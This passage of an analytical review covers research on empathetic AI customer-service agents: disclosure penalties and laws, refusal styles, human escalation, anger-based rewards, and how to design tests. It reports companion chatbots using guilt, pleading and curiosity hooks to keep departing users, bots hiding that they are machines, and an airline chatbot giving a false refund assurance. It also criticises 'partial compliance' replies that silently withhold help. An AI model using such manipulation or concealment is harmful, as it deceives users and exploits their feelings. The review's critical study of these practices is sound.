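In some label experiments, ratings fall little or not at all when people are told a response came from AI. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, ran two experiments on relationship advice, with 641 and 500 participants, and found limited evidence of a penalty for the AI label. In the first, AI-written advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality with a human label and 3.91 with an AI label. For human-written advice, the averages were 3.64 and 3.52. The effect of the label did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance, but all eight averages, across quality and three kinds of empathy, were lower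 with the AI label, so a small penalty fits these data better than none.

The researchers also excluded 288 of the 931 people recruited for the first experiment because these participants could not correctly recall their instructions. Excluding them makes the remaining groups less comparable. A label can't affect the ratings of people who overlook it, and customers who click through a chat window's opening notice may be no more attentive than the participants who were excluded.

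A better explanation for the conflicting results may be whose problem the reply addressed. Yin's and Rubin's participants described their own troubles and received a reply, while Festor's judged advice written for somebody else. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, outside readers also rated AI replies as more compassionate, even when they knew who had written them. Whether anyone really cares may matter more to people when the problem is their own, as it is for a customer with a complaint.

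### Choosing a human anyway

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose whether a human or an AI replied to them, whereas most label experiments assign the reply. In the first study, participants imagined themselves in 20 distressing situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. After each one, they picked from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", then read and rated a reply that really came from that source.

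In the last study, participants described six experiences from their own lives for which they would appreciate an empathetic reply, and chose a human or an AI to respond to each. They knew they would later receive replies to two of the six from the sources they had chosen.

| Study | Participants | Share of choices that went to AI | Advantage of AI replies in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
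| Imagined distress | 152 | 42.9% | 0.89 |
| Imagined distress, students | 196 | 42.2% | 0.83 |
| Imagined good and bad events, with selected human replies | 195 | 37.9% | 0.18 |
| Participants' own experiences | 148 | 41.6% | 0.26 |

In all four studies, people chose humans more often but rated the AI's replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The ratings measure empathy, except in the first study, where they average six questions about the quality of the reply. The AI's lead in ratings was smallest when the human replies came from trained crisis responders or from members of the public whose replies had already scored well.

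The preference for humans was consistent but modest, and participants chose the AI roughly four times in ten. Depending on the study, 11% to 26% of participants chose it most of the time. Some may have alternated between the decks out of curiosity, which would push the shares towards 50% and hide a stronger preference for either.

The ratings are harder to interpret than the choices because people rated only the replies they had asked for. Someone who picked the AI for a particular problem may have been more open to its reply that time. Customers usually don't choose whether an AI answers them, so we can't infer from the gap how they would rate its replies.

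Some critics of AI empathy argue that human sympathy is valuable partly because it takes effort, so Wenger and colleagues also asked participants how much effort had gone into each reply. Participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have answered as though the AI were a person, or judged effort by how caring the text seemed. Replies that seemed to take more effort were rated higher, whether they came from the AI or a human, and in two of the studies this link was significantly stronger for humans. An employee who visibly puts effort into a reply may therefore benefit more from it than an AI agent would.

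The participants did not know the people who replied, so the findings may not apply as well to support from friends. This matters less for customer service, where employees are usually strangers too. But the choice involved no delay in the first three studies, while real customers often have to queue for a person. Rubin's participants were willing to wait a substantial time for a human reply, according to Harvard's summary. These studies all concerned emotional support, so they did not test whether people would wait as long to find out where a parcel is.

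### When concealment pays

If customers value sympathy more when they believe a person wrote it, companies have an incentive to let them believe it. Based on Yin's figures, replacing human replies with AI ones would raise how heard people feel by about 0.6 points if they still thought a human wrote the replies, but would change it very little if they knew the truth.

The same figures show that a company may lose all of the improvement it saw in a pilot if it tests an agent without disclosing that it is AI and adds the disclosure later. The loan-collection agents that outperformed employees did not disclose that they were AI, which is a reason for caution about their results.

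Telling customers that an agent is a machine may make them discount its sympathy in particular, which would shrink an empathetic agent's lead over a neutral one. If disclosure lowered both agents' ratings by the same amount, empathy would still be worth adding. Rubin's results on sharing feelings and caring suggest that the lead shrinks, as does the first experiment in *Bots with Feelings*, where cheerfulness raised satisfaction only when the agent introduced itself as human.

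One argument for hiding that an agent is a machine is that customers who reject a capable one do so out of prejudice and to their own disadvantage. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop in sales to customers' subjective perception of machines, despite the chatbot's objective competence. In INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), Luo adds that chatbots can benefit consumers because lower labour costs allow lower prices.

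That defence doesn't answer the objection that people are entitled to know who or what they are dealing with. More than half of the customers in the experiment hung up when they found out they were talking to a machine. Concealment kept such people on the line by withholding a fact they would have acted on. If their view of machines was mistaken, the company could have tried to change it with a better offer or a record of good service. Its sales figures also don't measure whether customers benefited, because a renewed loan may or may not have been good for the borrower.

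Disclosing only after the decision has the same fault, because it protects sales by giving customers the information too late to affect their choice. Telling the parcel customer at the end of a simple tracking request would do less harm, but she might have explained her problem differently or asked for a person if she had known at the start.

A more practical reply is that customers may find out. If 3% of people recognise the machine on each call, as in Luo's experiment, about a quarter of those who receive ten calls will have recognised it at least once, assuming the calls are independent. They might react like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group, who learned of a hidden purpose and judged the campaign behind it more harshly. But that group was told at the start, and none of these experiments followed customers who discovered the truth months later, so a loss of trust is plausible but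 its size is unknown.

The penalty may also shrink as people get used to AI. In Luo's experiment, it was smaller among people with more experience of AI, and USC Marshall reports that in Yin's it was smaller among people with a more positive view of AI. But neither finding shows that using AI causes people to mind it less, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that frequent users did not tend to choose AI empathy more often.

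Familiarity could also close the gap between the two labels by lowering the value of human sympathy. Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere as people begin to assume that an AI wrote all of them. A company whose employees write their own messages would then have a reason to want other companies to disclose their use of AI reliably.

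### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note. It requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to ensure that users know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Users must be told no later than their first interaction, so companies cannot wait until a customer has bought something.

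Under Article 50, a company must also tell people when it uses a system to infer their emotions from biometric data, which can include the voice. This duty does not apply if an agent infers frustration only from typed words, even if it expresses the same sympathy as an agent that analyzes the voice.

Article 50 does not require a chatbot to reveal its commercial aim or its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding a disclosure of purpose, modelled on EU political advertising rules, which require advertisers to identify the sponsor. They caution that this would rely on what the company chooses to report, and argue that it should be binding and open to audit. Their experiment supports such a disclosure for chatbots designed to persuade, but the purpose of an agent that only tracks parcels is usually plain.

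American states differ on when bots must be disclosed. California's bot law, in force from July 2019, prohibited using an undisclosed bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence a vote. Utah's 2024 law, as amended in 2025, required businesses using generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it when a customer clearly asked, and set stricter rules for licensed professions in high-risk conversations. Maine's 2025 law required a clear notice wherever a chatbot might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it was human.

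As enacted, these laws would apply differently to the same shop. An agent called Emma that never mentions being an AI could break Maine's rule in an ordinary conversation about a parcel. Utah's general rule would require disclosure only if the customer asked. California's would depend on whether the shop meant to deceive the customer to make a sale, which is much harder to establish from a chat transcript. States have been revising such rules quickly, so a company operating in several of them needs to check each state's current text or disclose the AI at the start of every conversation.

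## How refusals, limits on persuasion and access to a human affect users

Disclosure determines what customers know about the agent. The remaining constraints limit what the agent may do: how it refuses requests, whether it may use customers' feelings to keep them talking, when it must hand over to a person, whether angry customers get better treatment, and what it may promise. The evidence includes randomised experiments (some outside customer service), a mathematical model and a small-claims ruling.

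### Ways of refusing

An agent can't see a caller's motive, so a rule strict enough to keep thieves out of other people's accounts will also stop some honest customers.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the US to play a user with a given motive and rate a chatbot's reply. One of the questions was which documents someone needs to verify a person's identity. The user asking it was either a notary preparing for a signing or someone planning to impersonate a stranger. Each participant rated eight replies, four of which helped fully. The other four were refusals of different kinds:

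- A flat refusal gave no reason.
- An explained refusal gave one.
- A redirection declined but offered related information.
- "Partial compliance" gave general information too vague to act on, and never mentioned that anything was missing.

The averages below are on seven-point scales and follow from the paper's regressions.

| Reply | Satisfaction, innocent motive | Satisfaction, harmful motive | Frustration, both motives | Seemed transparent, both motives |
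|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 5.7 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

A flat refusal lowered honest users' satisfaction by four points. Giving a reason restored about 0.8 of those points, and partial compliance restored about 2.4.

Zheng and colleagues write that people with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with innocent ones. The averages show the opposite for three of the four kinds of refusal, and no difference for partial compliance. The researchers based their claim on individual terms in a regression that also included whether the reply suited the motive. In this design, the motive and the refusal together determine that, so the regression can't separate the three effects. The averages don't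 have this problem, and they suggest that wrongly refused customers mind refusals most.

Partial compliance is a poor model for customer service because it hides the refusal, although the researchers recommend it. Suppose a customer asks how to change the address on her sister's order and gets a pleasant explanation of how address changes usually work. She may spend ten minutes trying to follow it before she realises that the answer was no. Participants rated a single reply and never had to act on it, so their ratings don't account for this wasted time. They also rated partial compliance about as transparent as an explained refusal, which shows that transparency scores are weak evidence of whether a reply was open.

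An agent could instead refuse openly and then give the same general information. Redirection, the closest reply the study tested, satisfied people much less than partial compliance did. The experiment can't show whether this was because its information was less useful or because people dislike hearing "no", since the two replies differed in both respects.

Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models seldom used partial compliance, and that the reward models used to score replies during training often ranked it last. They see this as a gap between training and what users want. The low scores may be partly deserved, because partial compliance misleads people about whether their question was answered.

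The experiment isolates the effect of a refusal's wording but doesn't measure the benefit of refusing, which goes mostly to people like the account owner, who never see or rate the chat. A company that tuned its refusals to satisfaction scores alone would refuse too little, since even the would-be wrongdoers in the study were happiest with full help.

### Guilt and curiosity at the goodbye

Some of the most direct experiments on manipulative tactics, such as making users feel guilty, are about companion apps. These apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character and generally earn more the longer people stay.

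De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how often companion apps use emotional manipulation when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, exchanging four pairs of messages before saying goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps replied manipulatively in 37% of cases on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, which shows that a companion app can operate without these tactics.

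The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and send a goodbye. Jessie answered with a randomly chosen reply, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of the replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to leave the app (0 to 100) |
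|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Plea not to abandon the companion | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pretended physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") kept them six times as long as an ordinary goodbye and drew about 16 times as many messages, though the paper gives the largest gain as 14 times. Some of that increase is almost automatic, because people had to write back to find out what the one more thing was.

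In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but left enjoyment unchanged, so enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Anger was linked to more messages but not to more time, apparently because people wrote back briefly to tell the companion off. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. About 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would have counted the angry replies and repeated goodbyes as success.

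Pleading raised the intention to leave the app by 24 points and pretended restraint raised it by 28, while the hint had no significant effect, even though readers found it manipulative. If these intentions predict behavior, the fear of losing customers should discourage companies from using the crudest tactics but not the hint, which was the most effective. This is a good argument for an explicit rule.

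However, the figures on the downsides are weaker than the engagement figures. They come from people who read a short exchange, and nobody tracked whether the people who stayed longer with Jessie later gave up on such apps. The ordinary goodbye in the reading experiment was also a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put some readers off. The hint might have done some damage compared with a friendly goodbye.

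### Longer use and loneliness

Extra time with a chatbot could still be worthwhile if it left people better off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

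People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Across all versions, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start.

The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Someone having a bad month may both talk to a chatbot more and become lonelier.

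At equal daily use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text. For the engaging voice, the difference was about 0.03 on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.11 on a five-point dependence scale. These small benefits are uncertain because the voice affected how long people talked. Adjusting for time therefore removes part of the voice's effect, and the result is no longer a purely randomized comparison.

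Loneliness also fell slightly over the four weeks, but everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the change. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long study with a control group. People felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion, and on most days they were less lonely afterwards than the control group. But loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, so a session may bring some relief without making much lasting difference.

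Time spent is therefore a poor measure of benefit. In the study by De Freitas and colleagues, conversations got longer without becoming more enjoyable. The heaviest users in the MIT–OpenAI trial were doing worse than the others, though heavy use may not have been the cause.

The findings on loneliness and dependence among companion app users have little bearing on ordinary service contacts. The parcel customer wants to get an answer and leave, and a long chat usually costs the shop money. She is also unlikely to become attached to its agent, because a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form, according to research cited in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025).

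The findings on goodbyes may carry over better to customer service. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't seem to need a relationship. A service agent could use much the same tactic when a customer tries to cancel a subscription, by saying "Before you cancel, there's something you should see on your account." De Freitas and colleagues did not test it in customer service, where people may be more impatient.

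### When a human takes over

Giving customers access to a human costs the company staff time. A second experiment at Alibaba shows when that time does some good.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 service workers and 680,676 chats on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. The AI agent in this study dealt with customers directly, whereas the earlier Alibaba assistant drafted replies for employees. The agent handled only standardised problems, which made up about 6% of chats. Of the workers, 302 chosen at random supervised the agent on these chats and handled the rest themselves, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves.

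On the standardised chats, which dealt with routine problems, using the agent cut the average duration by 16.8% and left repeat contacts about the same, but lowered ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Some of the time saved went to the supervisors' other customers, who had harder problems. Their chats were 1.8% shorter and their ratings 0.09 points higher, because the supervisors switched away from them less often. The average rating across all chats did not change significantly.

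Monitoring software called in a human to take over when a problem was beyond the agent (a technical escalation) or when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional escalation). Supervisors could also take over on their own judgement. The researchers compared each of these three kinds of chat with similar chats that workers in the other group had handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers returning within seven days | Rating |
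|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44% | +19% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3 points (borderline) | −0.52 |
| No human took over | 35% | −65% | No significant change | −0.86 |

Human help made up for the agent's technical limits but made the chat longer. It did much less for customers who were already upset. Emotional escalations tended to come late in the conversation, after frustration had built up. Supervisors who stepped in unprompted usually did so earlier and with better results.

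Workers also put less effort into the emotional escalations. They replied more slowly, sent fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions, though an AI judge rated their messages about as empathetic as in the other escalations. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on conversations they thought they couldn't fix. The pay scheme may have contributed, since workers earned a quality bonus only on chats that the agent couldn't handle, and nothing extra for winning back an angry customer passed on by the agent.

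The comparison probably exaggerates how badly emotional escalations went. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics of the customer, the worker and the conversation, but customers in emotional escalations had by definition become unhappy, while many in the matched chats must have stayed calm. A fairer comparison would be with customers who became equally frustrated with a human, and their ratings would also have been low.

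Emotional escalations account for under a fifth of the fall in ratings when weighted by their share of chats, while chats that no human took over account for about two-thirds. Customers in those chats were no more likely to return with the same problem, and the chats took about a third of the usual time. The researchers think these customers disliked the agent's way of communicating. Even a perfect handover of angry customers would therefore reverse only a small part of the fall in ratings.

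The experiment does not isolate the effect of giving customers access to a human. Every chat with the agent had a human supervisor, so there was no comparison group without human supervision. Software or a supervisor decided when to hand over a chat, so the experiment also didn't test letting customers ask for a person. A customer who knows she can reach a person might be more patient with an agent even if she never does, but this experiment couldn't detect that effect.

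### When anger earns help

Companies can use the same kind of emotion detection to decide who gets what, for example by offering a bigger voucher to an angrier customer. This is unfair to calm customers with the same problem, and it gives everyone a reason to sound furious. Some customers already exaggerate their complaints to get more out of chatbots, according to Texas McCombs' *How Can (A)I Help You?*

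*When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* (2025), by Yifan Yu, Wendao Xue, Lina Jia and Yong Tan, analyses the problem with game theory. Yu (2023), in *Algorithms and User Behaviors*, gives an earlier version of the model in full. Each customer has a natural level of anger, which reflects how much help she should get, and can display more anger than that at some cost in effort. The company can't observe her natural anger, so it bases its help on what she displays:

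help = β × displayed anger + a fixed amount

β measures how strongly the company responds to anger. If β is zero, every customer gets the same help. Exaggerating her anger by k points costs a customer k²/γ, where γ measures her talent for exaggeration. If she values each dollar of help at one dollar, she gains by exaggerating more until the added cost equals the added help, which happens at k = βγ/2.

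Suppose the parcel customer's natural anger is 5 and a fair credit for her is $5. Another customer has a smaller problem, so his natural anger is 3 and a fair credit is $3, but he is better at making a scene (γ is 12 for him and 4 for her). The shop adjusts the fixed amount so that the average credit is always $4.

| Response to anger (β) | Displayed anger, her and him | Credit, her and him | Credit minus cost of exaggerating, her and him |
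|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 and 9 | $3.00 and $5.00 | $2.00 and $2.00 |
| 0.5 | 6 and 6 | $4.00 and $4.00 | $3.75 and $3.25 |
| 0.25 | 5.5 and 4.5 | $4.13 and $3.88 | $4.06 and $3.69 |
| 0 | 5 and 3 | $4.00 and $4.00 | $4.00 and $4.00 |

When the shop takes anger at face value (β = 1), the wrong customer gets the larger credit and both customers waste effort. If the shop responds half as strongly, both are better off, although it still pays out the same $8. Yu calls the escalation a "rat race" because customers as a group can't gain from it.

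However, the parcel customer does slightly better when the shop responds weakly to anger (0.25) than when it ignores anger altogether, because a weak response still reflects some of the real difference between the two problems.

A less accurate detector can therefore help customers. Noisier readings are a poorer guide to who needs help, so the company's best policy is usually to rely on them less, which lowers β and gives customers less reason to exaggerate. In Yu's model, more noise makes customers better off on average and always makes the company worse off, so their combined welfare can rise or fall. A company that uses the detector at all will also respond to anger more strongly than is best for customers and company combined. The researchers conclude that governments should regulate how companies use emotional data.

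If the software consistently rates every customer's anger one point too high, rather than making random errors, the company can correct for this by lowering the fixed amount. But if it rates only the parcel customer's anger one point too low, perhaps because of how she speaks, she loses $1 when β is 1 and 25 cents when β is 0.25. A weaker response to anger therefore also limits the harm to customers whose feelings the software misreads.

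These results are theoretical and use no customer data. The model assumes that customers understand the company's rule and calculate how to respond to it, which few people do. But in the simulated complaints that Ng and colleagues studied, agents sometimes conceded too much to aggressive customers, which suggests that customers can benefit from anger even when nobody has designed a policy to reward it.

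The model also assumes that the company learns about a customer's need only from her anger, but the shop can look up the delivery record and see that this is her second late parcel. If the shop based the credit on that record, it wouldn't reward her anger or his acting. An agent could still acknowledge her frustration, as long as her tone didn't affect what she got.

### Wrong assurances about policy

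Sycophancy can lead an agent to promise what the company won't deliver, but an agent can also simply be wrong. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows what a single wrong answer can cost.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week. The airline refused the refund because it didn't allow applications after travel. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

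Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer.

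The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The damages seem to be $10 too low, because the two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used. The sum is trivial for an airline, though its staff also spent months on the emails and the defence. The wrong answer led to 15 months of waiting and a legal claim for Moffatt at a time of bereavement.

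The case is a single dispute, so it does not show how often agents give wrong assurances or how much a rule against such assurances would reduce them.

Moffatt v. Air Canada shows that a link to the correct policy may not protect a company. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the right information, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the policy there. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. To avoid the same outcome, a company has to make the agent's answer correct or have the agent pass the question to someone who knows.

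## How to isolate the effect of empathy or an ethical rule

Suppose a retailer wants to know whether its refund agent, which gives plain answers, would help customers more if it were empathetic. The retailer could add "be empathetic" to the agent's instructions, give half its customers the new version and compare the two groups' ratings. This would show whether the new instructions changed the ratings, but not whether empathy was the reason, because the instructions could also have made replies longer, slower or more generous. Higher ratings also wouldn't mean that more customers got their refunds.

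### Changing the tone and nothing else

*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that language models learn which words tend to occur together, so an instruction to change one quality of a text can change others too. Random assignment makes the two groups of customers alike, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the replies they receive still differ in everything the model changed along with the tone. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about experiments on text in general.

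The amount of money offered is the most obvious confound in tests of a refund agent. When Ng and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a written procedure for handling complaints, its score for how it treated customers rose from 2.20 to 2.71, and the share of simulated customers who accepted the outcome rose from 73% to 86%. But its average goodwill offer also rose, from about 11 to 20, so the customers may have been responding to the money.

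The retailer can avoid this by splitting the agent's work into two steps. The agent first decides whether a refund is due and writes a plain answer. A second step then adds an opening, which depends on the version:

| Version | Opening |
|---|---|
| Plain | None |
| Length-matched | "This message is about the shoes that you sent back two weeks ago." |
| Empathetic | "I'm sorry about this. Waiting two weeks for your own money is frustrating." |

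All three versions continue, "We approved your $40 refund today, and it will reach your card by Thursday." Both openings have 13 words, and both mention the two weeks, which shows that the agent has looked at the case. The difference between them is the sympathy. Comparing the length-matched version with the plain one shows the effect of the extra words alone. If adding an opening delays the reply by a second, the plain version should have the same delay.

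Researchers often don't match the length of the replies they compare. *Listening and Mirroring* (2026), a study of AI counsellors in virtual reality, acknowledges that its replies weren't matched for length, so longer replies may explain part of the effect on empathy ratings.

The evidence on whether length matters is mixed. Suh and colleagues found no significant effect of reply length on empathy ratings in 695 conversations. But *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each extra 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with 20% lower odds that the student's next message showed understanding. Emotional language made no detectable difference. The tutoring result is only a correlation, and harder questions probably get longer answers. Still, length could affect whether customers understand a reply even if it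 doesn't affect how empathetic they find it, and adding a length-matched version takes little extra work.

An agent that writes whole replies freely is harder to control, but the retailer can set a word limit. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) told three models to write between 100 and 150 words, and people rated the replies without knowing who had written them. Within that range, one reply can still be 50% longer than another, so the retailer should also compare the actual lengths.

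Adjusting for differences in the text afterwards is difficult. Feldman and colleagues represent each text as a long list of numbers that captures its content and style. A list that is too crude misses some of the unwanted differences, but one that is detailed enough to capture them also reveals which version the text came from, so no comparable texts remain. They therefore remove the information about the intended feature from the list before adjusting for the rest, which improved the estimates in their simulations.

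A fixed opening tests only one sympathetic sentence, whereas a fully empathetic agent might also ask better questions or explain a refusal more carefully. A retailer that wants to launch such an agent should also test all of these behaviors together, although it won't know which one made the difference.

### Checking tone and accuracy

The retailer should first check that the replies differ as intended. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built two IT support chatbots on GPT-3.5. One adapted its tone to the mood of each message, and the other was told to stay stoic and focus on the problem. The researchers then scored the sentiment of the replies. The stoic chatbot was close to neutral in 63 of 68 replies, and the other matched the user's mood in 82 of 91.

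Those counts also reveal a possible confound. Fourteen people used the emotional chatbot and 16 used the stoic one, so the emotional chatbot gave about 50% more replies per person (about 6.5 against 4.3). Users rated the emotional chatbot as more capable and trusted it more (4.14 against 3.13 out of 5), but the extra replies may have contributed to those ratings. A sentiment score doesn't measure the number of replies, so the retailer should compare message counts as well.

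Next, the retailer needs to know whether customers notice the sympathy. It could ask a separate group to rate the replies, or ask customers after they have answered the main questions, so that the word "empathy" doesn't influence their other answers. In the coaching study by Li and colleagues, users hardly noticed a difference that an AI judge detected easily. If customers hardly notice the sympathy and the test finds no benefit, the retailer learns that this version doesn't help, but it still doesn't know whether more obvious sympathy would help.

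To check that the empathetic agent is about as accurate as the plain one, the retailer should choose the largest drop in accuracy it would tolerate and collect enough data to rule out a larger one. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small sample will nearly always produce it. If the plain agent is right 95% of the time and the empathetic one is equally accurate, the retailer needs about 1,900 replies per version for an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of more than two percentage points. It can get these replies by running the same past customer messages through both versions before releasing the new one.

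### Rules that affect only some chats

The same approach works for an ethical rule, but many rules apply in only a few chats. Suppose the retailer wants to test a rule that the agent must offer a human whenever it refuses a refund, and refusals occur in 5% of chats. If the offer raises satisfaction by half a standard deviation in those chats, the average across all chats rises by only 0.025 standard deviations. Detecting that increase would take about 25,000 customers per version.

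The retailer can instead record every customer's first refusal under both versions and compare only the customers who were refused. It would then need about 63 refused customers per version, which means roughly 1,260 customers per version in total. This comparison is fair only if the two versions behave identically up to the refusal. If customers hear about the rule at the start of the chat, they may ask for different things, and the retailer must compare all customers again.

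The retailer can't switch off some rules for a test, such as disclosure where the law requires it, but it can vary the disclosure's wording or design. To find out whether a more prominent disclosure weakens the effect of empathetic replies, the retailer could test four versions, combining plain or empathetic replies with a brief or prominent disclosure. Detecting this interaction takes about four times as many customers as detecting an equally large average effect of either change.

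### Where to run the test

| Setting | Realism | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario study | Low: people read a chat and imagine a late refund | Very high: researchers fix every word | Low |
| Wizard of Oz study | Medium: people chat, but the problem is imaginary | Medium: hidden operators vary in skill and mood | High: an operator for every chat |
| Live laboratory chat | Medium: a working agent, but an imaginary problem | Fairly high: instructions are fixed, replies are not | Moderate |
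| Field experiment | High: real customers and real money | Lower: prices, staffing and season all change | High: thousands of customers, some of whom may get worse service |

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) describes a Wizard of Oz study in which hidden operators held 2,148 written conversations with 179 people, who thought they were dealing with an automated agent for an airline, an online shop, a travel agency or a telecoms company. Such conversations are hard to collect from real customer service because companies rarely share their chats, and public complaints on social media often break off when the company moves them to private messages. The study also let the researchers ask participants how they had felt, and their answers often differed from outside readers' judgements of those feelings.

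The operators tried to leave each participant in a positive, neutral or negative mood. They succeeded most clearly with the negative target, while conversations with positive and neutral targets ended in similar moods. Explanations and offers of help often led to neutral or grateful messages. Apologies and empathy often left customers annoyed or angry.

That last result is weak evidence against apologising, because the operators decided what to say as the conversation developed, and people mostly apologise when something has already gone wrong. A retailer using this method could avoid this problem by using a computer to randomise whether the operator adds a sympathetic sentence. Now that language models can hold the conversation themselves, hidden operators are mainly useful for testing abilities the agent doesn't have yet.

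Most of these settings involve a single contact, so they can't be used to detect a *novelty effect*, a response that fades as people get used to a change. Users may like a sympathetic opening at first but find it grating by the fifth time. Impressions can also improve: in Li and colleagues' six-week study, ratings of the coach's empathy rose by about 0.24 points a week after adjusting for which version people had, though the increase was only borderline significant (p = 0.053).

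The retailer therefore needs to follow customers for weeks. Before the test starts, it can identify the customers who returned goods most often in the previous year, then see whether the difference between versions shrinks among them. This is fairer than comparing first chats with fifth chats, because customers who contact the retailer five times have more problems than those who contact it once.

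### Assigning and counting customers

Each customer should be randomly assigned to one version and kept on it, rather than reassigned for every chat. In the first Alibaba experiment, 38% of chats were followed by another about the same issue within three days. If the retailer had a similar rate and randomised by chat, about 19% of its chats would be followed by one with the other version. In those cases, the retailer couldn't tell which version had caused the repeat contact or solved the problem.

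Chats from the same customer also tend to be similar, so counting them as independent exaggerates the evidence. If every customer has two chats and the two ratings correlate at 0.3, each pair contains about as much information as 1.5 independent chats. The analysis should use one result per customer or allow for the correlation.

When each person gets every version, as in Li and colleagues' study, one version can affect the ratings of the next. The coaches in that study changed weekly in a fixed cycle, from plain to standard to empathetic and back to plain, so the plain coach always followed the empathetic one unless it came first. Goodwill from the empathetic coach could therefore have raised the plain coach's ratings the following week. The retailer has enough customers to avoid this problem by giving each of them only one version.

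The results must include everyone assigned to each version of the agent, even those who quit, an approach called *intention-to-treat* analysis. Suppose each version gets 1,000 customers and solves the problems of 600. With the empathetic version, 100 customers with unsolved problems leave halfway through because the sympathy annoys them. Counting only completed chats gives the empathetic version a success rate of 67% (600 of 900) against 60% for the plain version, although both helped the same number of people. Li and colleagues enrolled 33 people and analysed 13, so their averages could easily have this bias.

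Randomly assigned groups can also affect each other when they share staff. If the empathetic version sends more customers to human employees, the queue also gets longer for customers using the plain version, which makes the empathetic version look better than it is. The retailer should track waiting times and, if necessary, give each group its own employees during the test.

### One main outcome, chosen in advance

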